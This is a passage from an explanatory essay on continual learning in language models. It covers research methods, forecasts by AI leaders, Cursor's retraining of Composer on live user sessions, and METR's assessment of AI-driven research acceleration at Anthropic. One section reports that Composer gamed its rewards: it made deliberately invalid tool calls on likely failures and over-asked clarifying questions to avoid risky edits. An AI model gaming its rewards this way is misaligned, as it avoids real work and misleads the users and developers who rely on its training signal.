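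A slot that accounts for 5% of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 batches scores $0.05 \times \ln 1 = 0$, so the program doesn't change it. Such a slot probably handles something general, such as grammar.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions, fell by 89% after ordinary training, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well. Sparsity alone did not explain the result, because updating every memory slot that the model used still caused forgetting. The sparse method also used a different optimiser, the rule for adjusting weights. When all three methods used the same optimiser, the sparse one still forgot less, but its advantage was smaller.

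Unlike most existing models, the model had a memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already-trained models and also reports little forgetting, whereas full training badly damaged their performance on grade-school maths. Both papers mainly test whether a model can learn facts, and an experienced analyst's judgement might be harder to store in a few hundred memory slots.

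### Why learning from its own attempts protects a model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the source of the training examples strongly affects how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-weight model on maths, science questions and tool use. Some versions learned from supplied answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and others from their own attempts through reinforcement learning. At the same level of skill on the new task, the versions trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

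The explanation involves how far training moves the model's answers from where they started. Researchers measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for old answer probabilities $p$ and new ones $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Suppose there are two correct ways to write the shop's revenue query. The model writes the first with probability 0.3, the second with probability 0.1, and a wrong query otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct query can raise these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. This eliminates the wrong queries and keeps the two correct ones in the same proportion, for a divergence of $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$ from the original model. If the analyst's examples all use the second query, SFT pushes its probability towards 1, and the divergence approaches $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Both methods produce a model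 that always gets the answer right, but SFT moves it much further from its original behaviour.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward finds the successful solution with the smallest divergence. They then tested the link between divergence and forgetting in a small network that classified digits as odd or even. Divergence on the new task, measured from the old model to the new, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about an older task. Measured in the other direction, as in the formula above, it explained 93%. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%, which casts some doubt on methods that protect the weights themselves. In the language models, divergence explained 71%.

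Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends on how far the trained model diverges from the original, rather than on the training method. A model trained only on its own correct attempts, without penalties for wrong ones, forgot about as little as one trained with GRPO. When the researchers trained the small network on supervised labels chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

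Researchers still don't know why a large divergence on one task damages others, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models. The study also doesn't cover training on attempts by an earlier version of the model. A deployed model would often have to learn that way, because the result of the advice about winter coats arrives months later.

### When there are examples but no reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and many jobs provide only examples of good work. In their 2026 paper, Shenfeld and colleagues propose self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the method that later gave mixed results when Harrington's team tried a modified version. It uses a model as its own teacher:

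1. The model answers a question without help.
2. A copy of the model, with an expert's answer to the question in its context window, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that attempt, or a different token instead.
3. The training program moves the unaided model towards those probabilities.

The teacher is a copy of the model whose weights are a running average of the model's recent weights. A fixed copy fell behind as the model improved, and using the current model as its own teacher made training unstable.

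On a tool-use task, the model solved 42% of the problems without help and all of them when shown the expert's answer. Its answers with that help also diverged less from its original behaviour (0.68) than those of a model trained directly on the expert's answers (1.26). The table shows the results of training on three tasks separately. Each cell lists the score on the new task, then the average over six older abilities.

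| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then extra training to restore old abilities | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT did best on every new task and lost at most one point on the old ones. It also taught the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The model then answered 89% of direct questions completely correctly and 98% of indirect ones, compared with 80% of both after SFT. But looking up facts like these worked at least as well as training, since a model with the right article in its context window scored 91% and 100%.

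SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its context. On chemistry, a 3-billion-weight model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while a 7-billion-weight model did four points better and a 14-billion-weight model did seven points better. The trained model sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, because it had learned the phrase from its teacher. SDFT also needs an expert's answer for every question. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method, SDPO, that instead gives the teacher feedback such as error messages, which a deployed agent could collect much more easily than expert answers.

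### Moving saved lessons into the weights

An agent that already keeps notes could give the teacher those notes as help. It would attempt tasks, write lessons, train until it behaved as if the lessons were in its context, and start again with new lessons. This would free space in the context window, and each round could build on the last.

In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (June 2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this loop on agents that answer questions by searching the web, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. When the models trained on their own attempts, as in SDFT, performance rose in the first round and then collapsed over later rounds.

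The lessons themselves caused some of the problem. Lessons that recorded details of particular tasks helped only briefly, and 74% of them contained a specific web address or site name, which is of little use for a new question. Lessons that stated general strategies stayed useful for longer.

The timing of the lessons also mattered. When the teacher saw every lesson throughout a task, advice about finishing an answer could affect it before it had searched for anything. By the third round, models trained this way gave 64% of their answers without searching. Models never skipped searching entirely when a language model selected lessons to suit each step.

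Even with both improvements, training on the model's own attempts could still fail. After one update, the 4-billion-parameter model's attempts averaged 21.9 turns, compared with 4.5 for the teacher. In a long search, one bad turn leads to others, and the teacher can only suggest the best next step from a position it would never have reached itself. The stable approach was to have the teacher complete the whole task with access to the lessons, then train the model only on the successful attempts. Performance then stayed above the starting level through repeated rounds.

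This seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that training on the teacher's attempts worked worse than training on the model's own. But their tool-use task required choosing the right call, not conducting a long search, and they measured damage to unrelated abilities. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested only web research, so their agents might have lost other abilities undetected.

It is also unclear how far those agents taught themselves. The main text describes the teacher as the same model with lessons in its context, but according to a statement at the end, DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, generated the teacher's attempts. If so, some of the lasting gain may have come from copying a stronger model. Keeping only successful attempts also requires questions with known answers.

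### Parts that learn at different speeds

The human brain avoids some of this conflict by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly, and the neocortex, which changes slowly. Researchers at Google have designed models with a similar division.

*Titans* (2025) combines three parts. One uses attention, the mechanism by which language models relate tokens to each other, over a limited stretch of recent text. Another is a set of fixed weights that hold knowledge about the task. The third is a small neural network that serves as long-term memory and continues to change its weights while the model is in use. If $M_t$ is the memory after token $t$, then

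$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t.$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the memory predicted the information in the new token $x_t$, so a surprising token causes a large change. $S_t$ carries some of that surprise over to the next tokens, $\eta_t$ sets how long it persists, and $\theta_t$ sets how much it changes the memory. $\alpha_t$ controls how quickly old material fades. The paper reports that Titans can handle more than two million tokens of context. Its tests include finding a fact in a long text and analysing DNA, which measure memory within one input rather than the ability to learn a job over several months.

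In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design on a small scale because Google had not released its code and the original paper left several details open. Adding the memory improved predictions of which film a user would watch next, raising a ranking score from 0.342 to 0.437, though an established method scored 0.445. The researchers then froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory on news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly made it worse. They suggest that the frozen part may not have supplied information in a form the memory could use. Their text inputs were at most 512 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence about how Titans handles very long texts, but it is evidence against the idea that a model can keep learning just by updating an attached memory.

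*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea from one fast memory to blocks of weights that update at a range of speeds. If one block updates every thousand tokens and another every million, the fast block changes a thousand times for each change in the slow one. It can adapt to current work while the slow block preserves older knowledge. The paper treats forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to store more. Updating at different speeds can therefore delay forgetting or make it more selective, but can't eliminate it.

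The paper's test model, Hope, did better than standard designs on several benchmarks, including tests of continual learning. According to the publication Transformer, Hope had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, and the AI researcher Chris Paxton thought it still seemed far from useful on anything beyond toy tasks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea wasn't new and that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. He added that people still have to prepare the data, and that when several parts of a model learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. Google's tests didn't check whether Hope could learn new skills in real-world settings. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, said the method might be enough for continual learning, but that he doubted it.

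## What have developers predicted, and what have they built?

Forecasts of how long it will take before AI models learn from their work range from one year to twenty. By early December 2026, many commercial agents kept notes between sessions, and the software company Cursor had trained a coding model on its users' reactions as often as every five hours. Notes can hold facts about one customer, and Cursor's model learns habits that suit most of its users. Neither method comes close to learning a particular job the way an experienced employee does.

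### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, David Silver, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Rich Sutton published an essay called *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, because imitating people can't take them far beyond what people already know. The essay proposed a research direction and did not announce a working system.

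On the Big Technology Podcast on 30 July 2025, the host, Alex Kantrowitz, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about Patel's complaint that a model is stuck with the abilities it has at release (The Singju Post, 2025). Amodei replied that models could transform the economy even if nobody ever solved this problem. He imagined 10 million Nobel laureates who couldn't read new textbooks, and thought they would still make many breakthroughs in biology.

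He also thought the problem might be easier than it looks. Reasoning had seemed like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until reinforcement learning overcame it. Transformer later quoted Amodei as having "some evidence" that continual learning is easier than it seems, but in the transcript he said "maybe some evidence", and he didn't describe the evidence.

Amodei suggested two approaches. One was a context window of 100 million words, which he estimated is about as many as a person hears in a lifetime. The other was to train models with two loops, an inner one in which the agent learns during a task and an outer one in which it learns from one task to the next. The shop's agent already has something like the inner loop, since it can use the analyst's correction right away, but it would need the outer loop to remember the correction in April.

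Kantrowitz also asked Amodei about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who by Kantrowitz's account thought human-level AI might need a couple of new techniques. Amodei answered that Anthropic was developing new techniques every day, so he and Hassabis may disagree less than Kantrowitz implied.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), gave a much longer forecast. In November 2025 he told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out", because models generalise less reliably than people do. He pictured the system as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a keen student who knows little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. He thought its release would begin a period of trial and error.

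Patel suggested that the first company with such a learner could put copies to work in every job and dominate all of them. Sutskever called this a valid argument but expected companies to specialise. He reasoned that a firm that had used a lot of computation and experience to become good at litigation, for example, would be hard to catch, and rivals might prefer to learn something else.

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted on the No Priors podcast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). The prediction led some people online to wonder whether Anthropic knew something that other researchers didn't. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution, according to Transformer.

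Amodei allowed more time than Douglas. In a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei*, he said there was a good chance that Anthropic would solve the problem within a year or two. Patel asked when an AI that had worked for him for six months would satisfy him as much as a human video editor who had done the same. Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | When it falls due |
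|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years | 2030 to 2045 |
| Douglas, by January 2026 | Continual learning solved satisfactorily in 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A good chance of solving it in one or two years | February 2027 to February 2028 |

Amodei and Sutskever disagree partly about what would count as a solution, so both their forecasts could come true. Amodei lists longer context windows among the ways to solve continual learning and describes the obstacles to them as engineering problems. Sutskever has in mind a system that learns as efficiently as a person, which he thinks nobody yet knows how to build.

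Amodei also doubted that models needed continual learning. He argued to Patel that broad training combined with learning inside the context window might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and pointed out that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. In another interview that February, he told the columnist Ross Douthat that not building continual learning might be one way to keep AI systems safe.

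All three men have a commercial interest in these forecasts. Anthropic sells models with fixed weights, and Amodei told Patel that its annual revenue rate grew from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Anthropic benefits if customers believe that such models are good enough and investors believe that better ones are coming. SSI was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion when Meta offered to buy it. Sutskever says SSI differs from other companies mainly in its technical approach, which is worth more if their approaches are about to stall.

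A company's spending can reflect uncertainty about customer demand as well as its leaders' technical forecasts. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei spends more cautiously than his rivals because a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. He told Patel that he was mainly unsure how quickly customers would adopt more capable models. If he bought enough computing power to support $1 trillion of revenue and Anthropic received only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt even if his technical forecast had been right.

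### Notes and skills

Most learning in commercial agents doesn't change the model's weights. The publication Transformer explains that Claude, for example, saves information from a user's chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

Coding agents keep much of what they learn in ordinary text files. Claude Code starts a session by reading CLAUDE.md, a file programmers use to record how a project works. With skill files, the agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the full file only when needed, so a large collection of skills takes up little of the context window.

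A change to such a file takes effect the next time the harness loads it, for everyone who shares the file. If the shop's analyst and her colleague use the same project notes, both benefit from the line about `net_amt`. Another shop with an equally confusing column would have to discover the problem itself.

Amodei cites programming as evidence that this may be enough. He told Patel that customers rarely complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of what earlier programmers did. Amodei took this as support for his view, since the model can learn in one session what might take a new engineer six months.

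They agree about programming, but the remaining question is how many other jobs leave such a complete record. An agent can read everything a company has written down and still miss what its employees never thought to write. The shop's database contained every sale and refund, but the agent misread `net_amt` until someone with the accounts corrected it.

### Training a coding model on its users

Cursor makes a program for writing code with AI agents, and it retrains its own model, Composer, on what happens when people use it. Cursor described the method in March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that developers normally train coding models in simulated software projects. They can copy the computer quite accurately in a simulation, but the person giving it instructions is much harder to imitate. Cursor therefore uses real sessions,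 in a cycle with five steps:

1. Programmers work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. A training program calculates how to change all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its own tests, including one called CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
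5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Users receive these versions through Auto, a setting that chooses a model for the user. Cursor had previously used the same approach for Tab, which suggests edits as a programmer types.

Short training rounds benefit users, and they also help training because Composer learns almost entirely from attempts by its current version. Jackson and colleagues write that older attempts would make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a habit past the point where it helps. Learning from its own recent attempts may also limit how much Composer forgets, if the results Shenfeld and colleagues found in smaller models apply to it.

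Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| An edit by the agent stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and hard to interpret without the starting values. If 10% of users had sent dissatisfied replies, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to 6.9%. Jackson and colleagues don't say which they mean, how many users took part, or how many training cycles separated the versions. The first two measures also depend on what users notice, since a programmer may keep an edit without noticing that it contains a bug.

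The results are still stronger evidence for learning during deployment than most companies offer, because they compare versions on real work. But they come from the company selling the product, and no outside group has published a replication.

### What Composer can learn from one user

All of Composer's users share the same weights, so a useful habit it learns from some users can benefit the rest. But it learns very little from any one user. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy and say that training needs large batches to make progress.

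If users kept 80% of Composer's edits and a new version raised this to 80.5%, Cursor would need about 51,000 edits from each version for the difference to equal two standard errors. A team that makes 200 edits a day would take more than eight months to produce enough for one version, while a company with hundreds of thousands of users could collect them quickly.

A single correction about `net_amt` would have almost no effect among billions of tokens. If it did affect the weights, it might do harm, since another customer's `net_amt` could already exclude refunds. Cursor is exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations, but didn't present this as a finished feature in its March account. A shop that wants its agent to remember the correction is better off storing it in a note.

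Longer tasks will also change the feedback. In March, users usually responded to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for several hours at a time, which would produce fewer but better judgements, because users would be judging a finished piece of work.

### How Composer gamed its rewards

Composer twice found ways to avoid a bad reward without doing better work. In the first case, Cursor discarded any attempt in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls when an attempt was likely to fail.

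Suppose that Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, and that success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. An honest attempt is then worth $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ points on average. A broken call is worth zero because the attempt never reaches the training program. Each failed honest attempt makes honest attempts at similar tasks less likely, which makes broken calls more likely even though nothing rewards them directly. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

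In the second case, Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. This was harder to recognise as a fault because questions are often useful, but the reward never penalised asking too many. Cursor noticed the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward to stabilise its behaviour.

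Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with, because real users want the work done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. This is only partly reassuring, because users who received broken tool calls were surely unhappy, but Cursor's own software discarded those attempts before that unhappiness could affect training. In the second case, the company caught the problem because people were monitoring how often the model edited code.

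### Why Cursor could do this first

Composer has a much narrower purpose than Claude or ChatGPT. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the company cares only about software engineering inside its own product and wants to use all of the model's capacity for that. He says this lets Cursor run a smaller model that costs about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Opus.

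Catastrophic forgetting matters less in a specialised model. If training on code makes Composer worse at French poetry, few of Cursor's customers will mind. The developer of a general model would have to check thousands of uses for damage before every release.

Code also provides unusually quick and clear feedback, because programmers soon keep, change or delete what the agent wrote. A lawyer might not find out for a year whether an agent's advice was good. Cursor's success is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work in a law firm.

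Live training on real sessions can refine a capable model, but even Cursor still relies on conventional training for larger improvements. In May 2026 the company released Composer 2.5 as a separate version. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 and 2.5 both build on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has made its weights public.

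### Platforms and start-ups

Other companies sell tools for a similar cycle. Datawizz (2026), a start-up founded in 2025, announced a "Continuous Learning" service in January 2026 for businesses that run their own specialised models. It collects prompts, answers and their outcomes, and converts them into training examples. For a customer-support model, an employee's edits to a suggested reply show which wording was better, and a ticket that a customer reopens counts as a failure.

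The customer decides how often to retrain, so "continuous" describes the data collection better than the learning. Datawizz tests each update against recent traffic and releases it in stages. The company promises improvements that "compound over time", but its announcement includes no measurements. Prime Intellect offers a training platform with a similar purpose, which updates an agent's weights using data from the agent's real work. In both cases, a lesson reaches everyone who uses the retrained model, but not customers who have separate models.

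| Product | What changes | How often | Who benefits from a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat memory | A database of saved information | As the user chats | That user |
| Project notes and skill files | Text in the harness | Whenever somebody, or an agent, edits a file | Anyone who shares the file |
| Cursor's Composer | All the weights | Up to every five hours | Everyone who uses the new version |
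| Datawizz's and Prime Intellect's platforms | The weights of a customer's model | When the customer retrains it | Everyone who uses that model |

Several newer companies hope to build models that learn more from each experience. One of them, Engram, is trying to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights. If it succeeds, the model could learn an organisation's habits without needing a note for each one.

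Sutton and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to pursue a more radical version of this bet. According to the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, they want to build a mind with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton believes that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence, and both founders think training on synthetic data is a big mistake.

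Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop that repeatedly resets a few little-used units in a network. He and his colleagues designed it mainly for a different problem, in which a network that trains for a long time gradually loses its ability to learn. Solving that problem doesn't by itself preserve what the network already knows, so Oak Lab still has to show that these ideas can prevent forgetting in a large model.

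The large laboratories have also published research on new designs, including Google's Titans and Nested Learning. The Indian Express links the untested proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik to Meta's research group FAIR and to three universities and colleges.

### Did 2026 solve continual learning?

Douglas's forecast is hard to score because he didn't define "satisfying". He can't have meant saved notes, because Claude Code already used them in 2025 and there would have been nothing left to predict.

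Composer meets a stricter standard, since its weights change during deployment and its users seem to benefit. But it learns slowly from each person, Cursor's engineers design its rewards, and it does one kind of work. Bing Liu, the textbook author, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and take in new information without overwriting old memories. Cursor's engineers do much of the work of collecting data and defining the problem for Composer.

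Researchers still treated continual learning as an open problem in July 2026. That month, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* called it the next question for language models and said the field mostly framed it as managing a model's context.

The models released since then also show no clear sign of a breakthrough. Improvements still arrived as new versions in late November, when Mowshowitz's newsletter discussed OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini Neon. Version numbers are weak evidence, because developers can update a model between numbered releases, as Cursor did with Composer. But a laboratory with a general solution would have strong commercial reasons to announce it, as Cursor did with a much more limited one.

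With a few weeks of 2026 left, the public evidence is against Douglas's forecast if it meant something well beyond notes and specialised retraining. A laboratory could still have a better method in private. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many techniques for testing and aligning models assume a single fixed model, so a company might hesitate to release such a method even if it worked.

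## Does each round of improvement speed up the next?

AI models have probably sped up research at Anthropic. But the public evidence doesn't yet show that each improvement makes the next one bigger, either at Anthropic or in experiments with self-improving agents.

An agent that improves itself changes its own notes, code or weights. At a laboratory, engineers build a new model by using the current one to write training code, prepare data and run experiments. In the notation used earlier, the update rule $f$ now includes the laboratory's staff and data centres, so how well $f$ works depends only partly on the current model.

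Companies disagree about whether to call this recursive self-improvement. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some use the term whenever AI helps make new models, while others mean AI that makes them without human help. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that the first kind has been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Neither definition settles whether progress speeds up, because even an AI that designs its successor alone could find each improvement harder than the last.

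### Adding up the gains

Suppose that every round of improvement takes the same time. The first adds 10 points to a model's score, and each later round adds $r$ times as much as the one before. If $r$ isn't exactly 1, the total after $n$ rounds is

$$10\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = 10 \times \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}.$$

| $r$ | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
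|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 17.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 27 | 65 | 88 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 36 | 260 | 1,867 |

When $r$ is 0.5, the total gain never passes 20 points. When $r$ is 1, the model gains 10 points every round, so progress doesn't speed up. The gains grow from round to round only when $r$ is above 1.

These cases are hard to tell apart early on. After three rounds, the totals for 0.9 and 1.2 differ by only 9 points, which measurement error could easily hide.

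The value of $r$ also depends on the scale used to measure improvement. If a model answers 50% of a test correctly, then 75%, then 87.5%, its second gain is half its first, but both gains halve its error rate. No score can pass 100%, so gains on a single test must eventually shrink even if the model keeps getting better. An index that combines tests of different difficulty partly avoids this problem.

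### What makes later rounds smaller

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. A weak verifier also limits progress, because a system has to recognise a better version to keep it. When Song and colleagues had models judge their own maths answers, the generation-verification gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds.

Computing power is the other common limit. However quickly a model proposes ideas, somebody has to run experiments to find out which ones work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

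$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}.$$

Here $L$ is research labour, from people and AI together, and $C$ is the computing power available for research. Doubling both doubles the speed of progress, but doubling only the labour multiplies it by $2^{0.55} \approx 1.46$. Ten times the labour multiplies it by only about 3.5, because the extra researchers, human or AI, have to share the same computers.

This formula can be connected to $r$ by adding a term for harder problems. Suppose that from one round to the next, labour grows by a factor of $l$, research computing grows by a factor of $c$, and the work needed for the same gain grows by a factor of $h$. Then

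$$r = \frac{l^{0.55} \times c^{0.45}}{h}.$$

If each new model raises research labour by 50% and computing power stays the same, the top of the fraction is about 1.25. Progress then accelerates if the next 10 points take 10% more work ($r$ is 1.14), but slows down if they take 40% more ($r$ is 0.89).

If the company in the second case also doubles its research computing every round, $r$ is 1.22. An outsider would see accelerating progress, even though the help from AI alone isn't enough to sustain it. The acceleration would last only as long as the company could keep buying computers at that rate.

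### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a laboratory comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. The researchers interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, staff surveys and internal analyses.

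The main measure was an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks in general about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

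The estimate of 1.9 depends a good deal on how researchers analyse the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Some speed-up seems likely, but 1.9 is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

The comparison may also overstate how much progress sped up in the past year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons, which are that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Reinforcement learning works best on easily checked tasks, so a model could improve faster on them than on work that is hard to grade. But METR also found signs that the index had sometimes understated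 improvements in real-world work.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

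There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its conclusion also went against expectations. Diminishing returns made a large acceleration seem unlikely, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected one.

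Anthropic's public risk report in August claimed a smaller effect, putting the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "less than two" was accurate but misleading.

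KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

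### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. That is a share of the increase in speed, not of the research itself. If Anthropic is now progressing at 1.9 times its old speed, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's help Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.18 times its old speed.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the change. It is less sure about other causes, but thinks they probably played a large part in late 2025.

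Tadepalli objects that this leaves out research compute, which laboratories use to test ideas before a large training run. If AI makes researchers more productive, their laboratory has a strong reason to buy more compute, because otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait to be tested. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the added compute is counted.

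A simplified case shows how the share can drop so far. Suppose research labour and research compute both double, and progress doubles in speed. The extra labour alone would have raised the speed to 1.46 times the original, which is 46% of the increase. The other 54% came from the extra compute, or from having both at once.

One could argue that the computers should count as part of AI's contribution too, since the company bought them because AI made them worth having. Whether to count them this way makes little difference to explaining the past year. It matters more for predicting the next few years, because a company can give every researcher a better model at once, but has to find the money, chips and electricity for each further doubling of its computing power.

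Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying the company's strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

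Greenblatt's model partly reconciles these figures, because in it 12 times the labour with the same computing power gives only $12^{0.55} \approx 3.9$ times the speed. That is still well above METR's estimate, so employees are probably exaggerating, or thinking of the tasks at which AI helps them most. In the same model, doubling the speed would take about 3.5 times the labour.

Counting lines of code is another way to estimate the effect. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Eight times the code would mean eight times the research only if every project still needed the same amount of code. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it for each idea, including tools and checks they would once have skipped. Kwa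 tries several standard economic models, and all of them imply that researchers are more than twice as productive as before.

This result assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. That may be generous, because language models often write longer code than people do. Kwa notes that other people at METR disagree with his modelling and his conclusion. His figure also describes output per researcher, and a laboratory that doubled this output would progress less than twice as fast unless its computing power also grew.

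### From assistant to researcher

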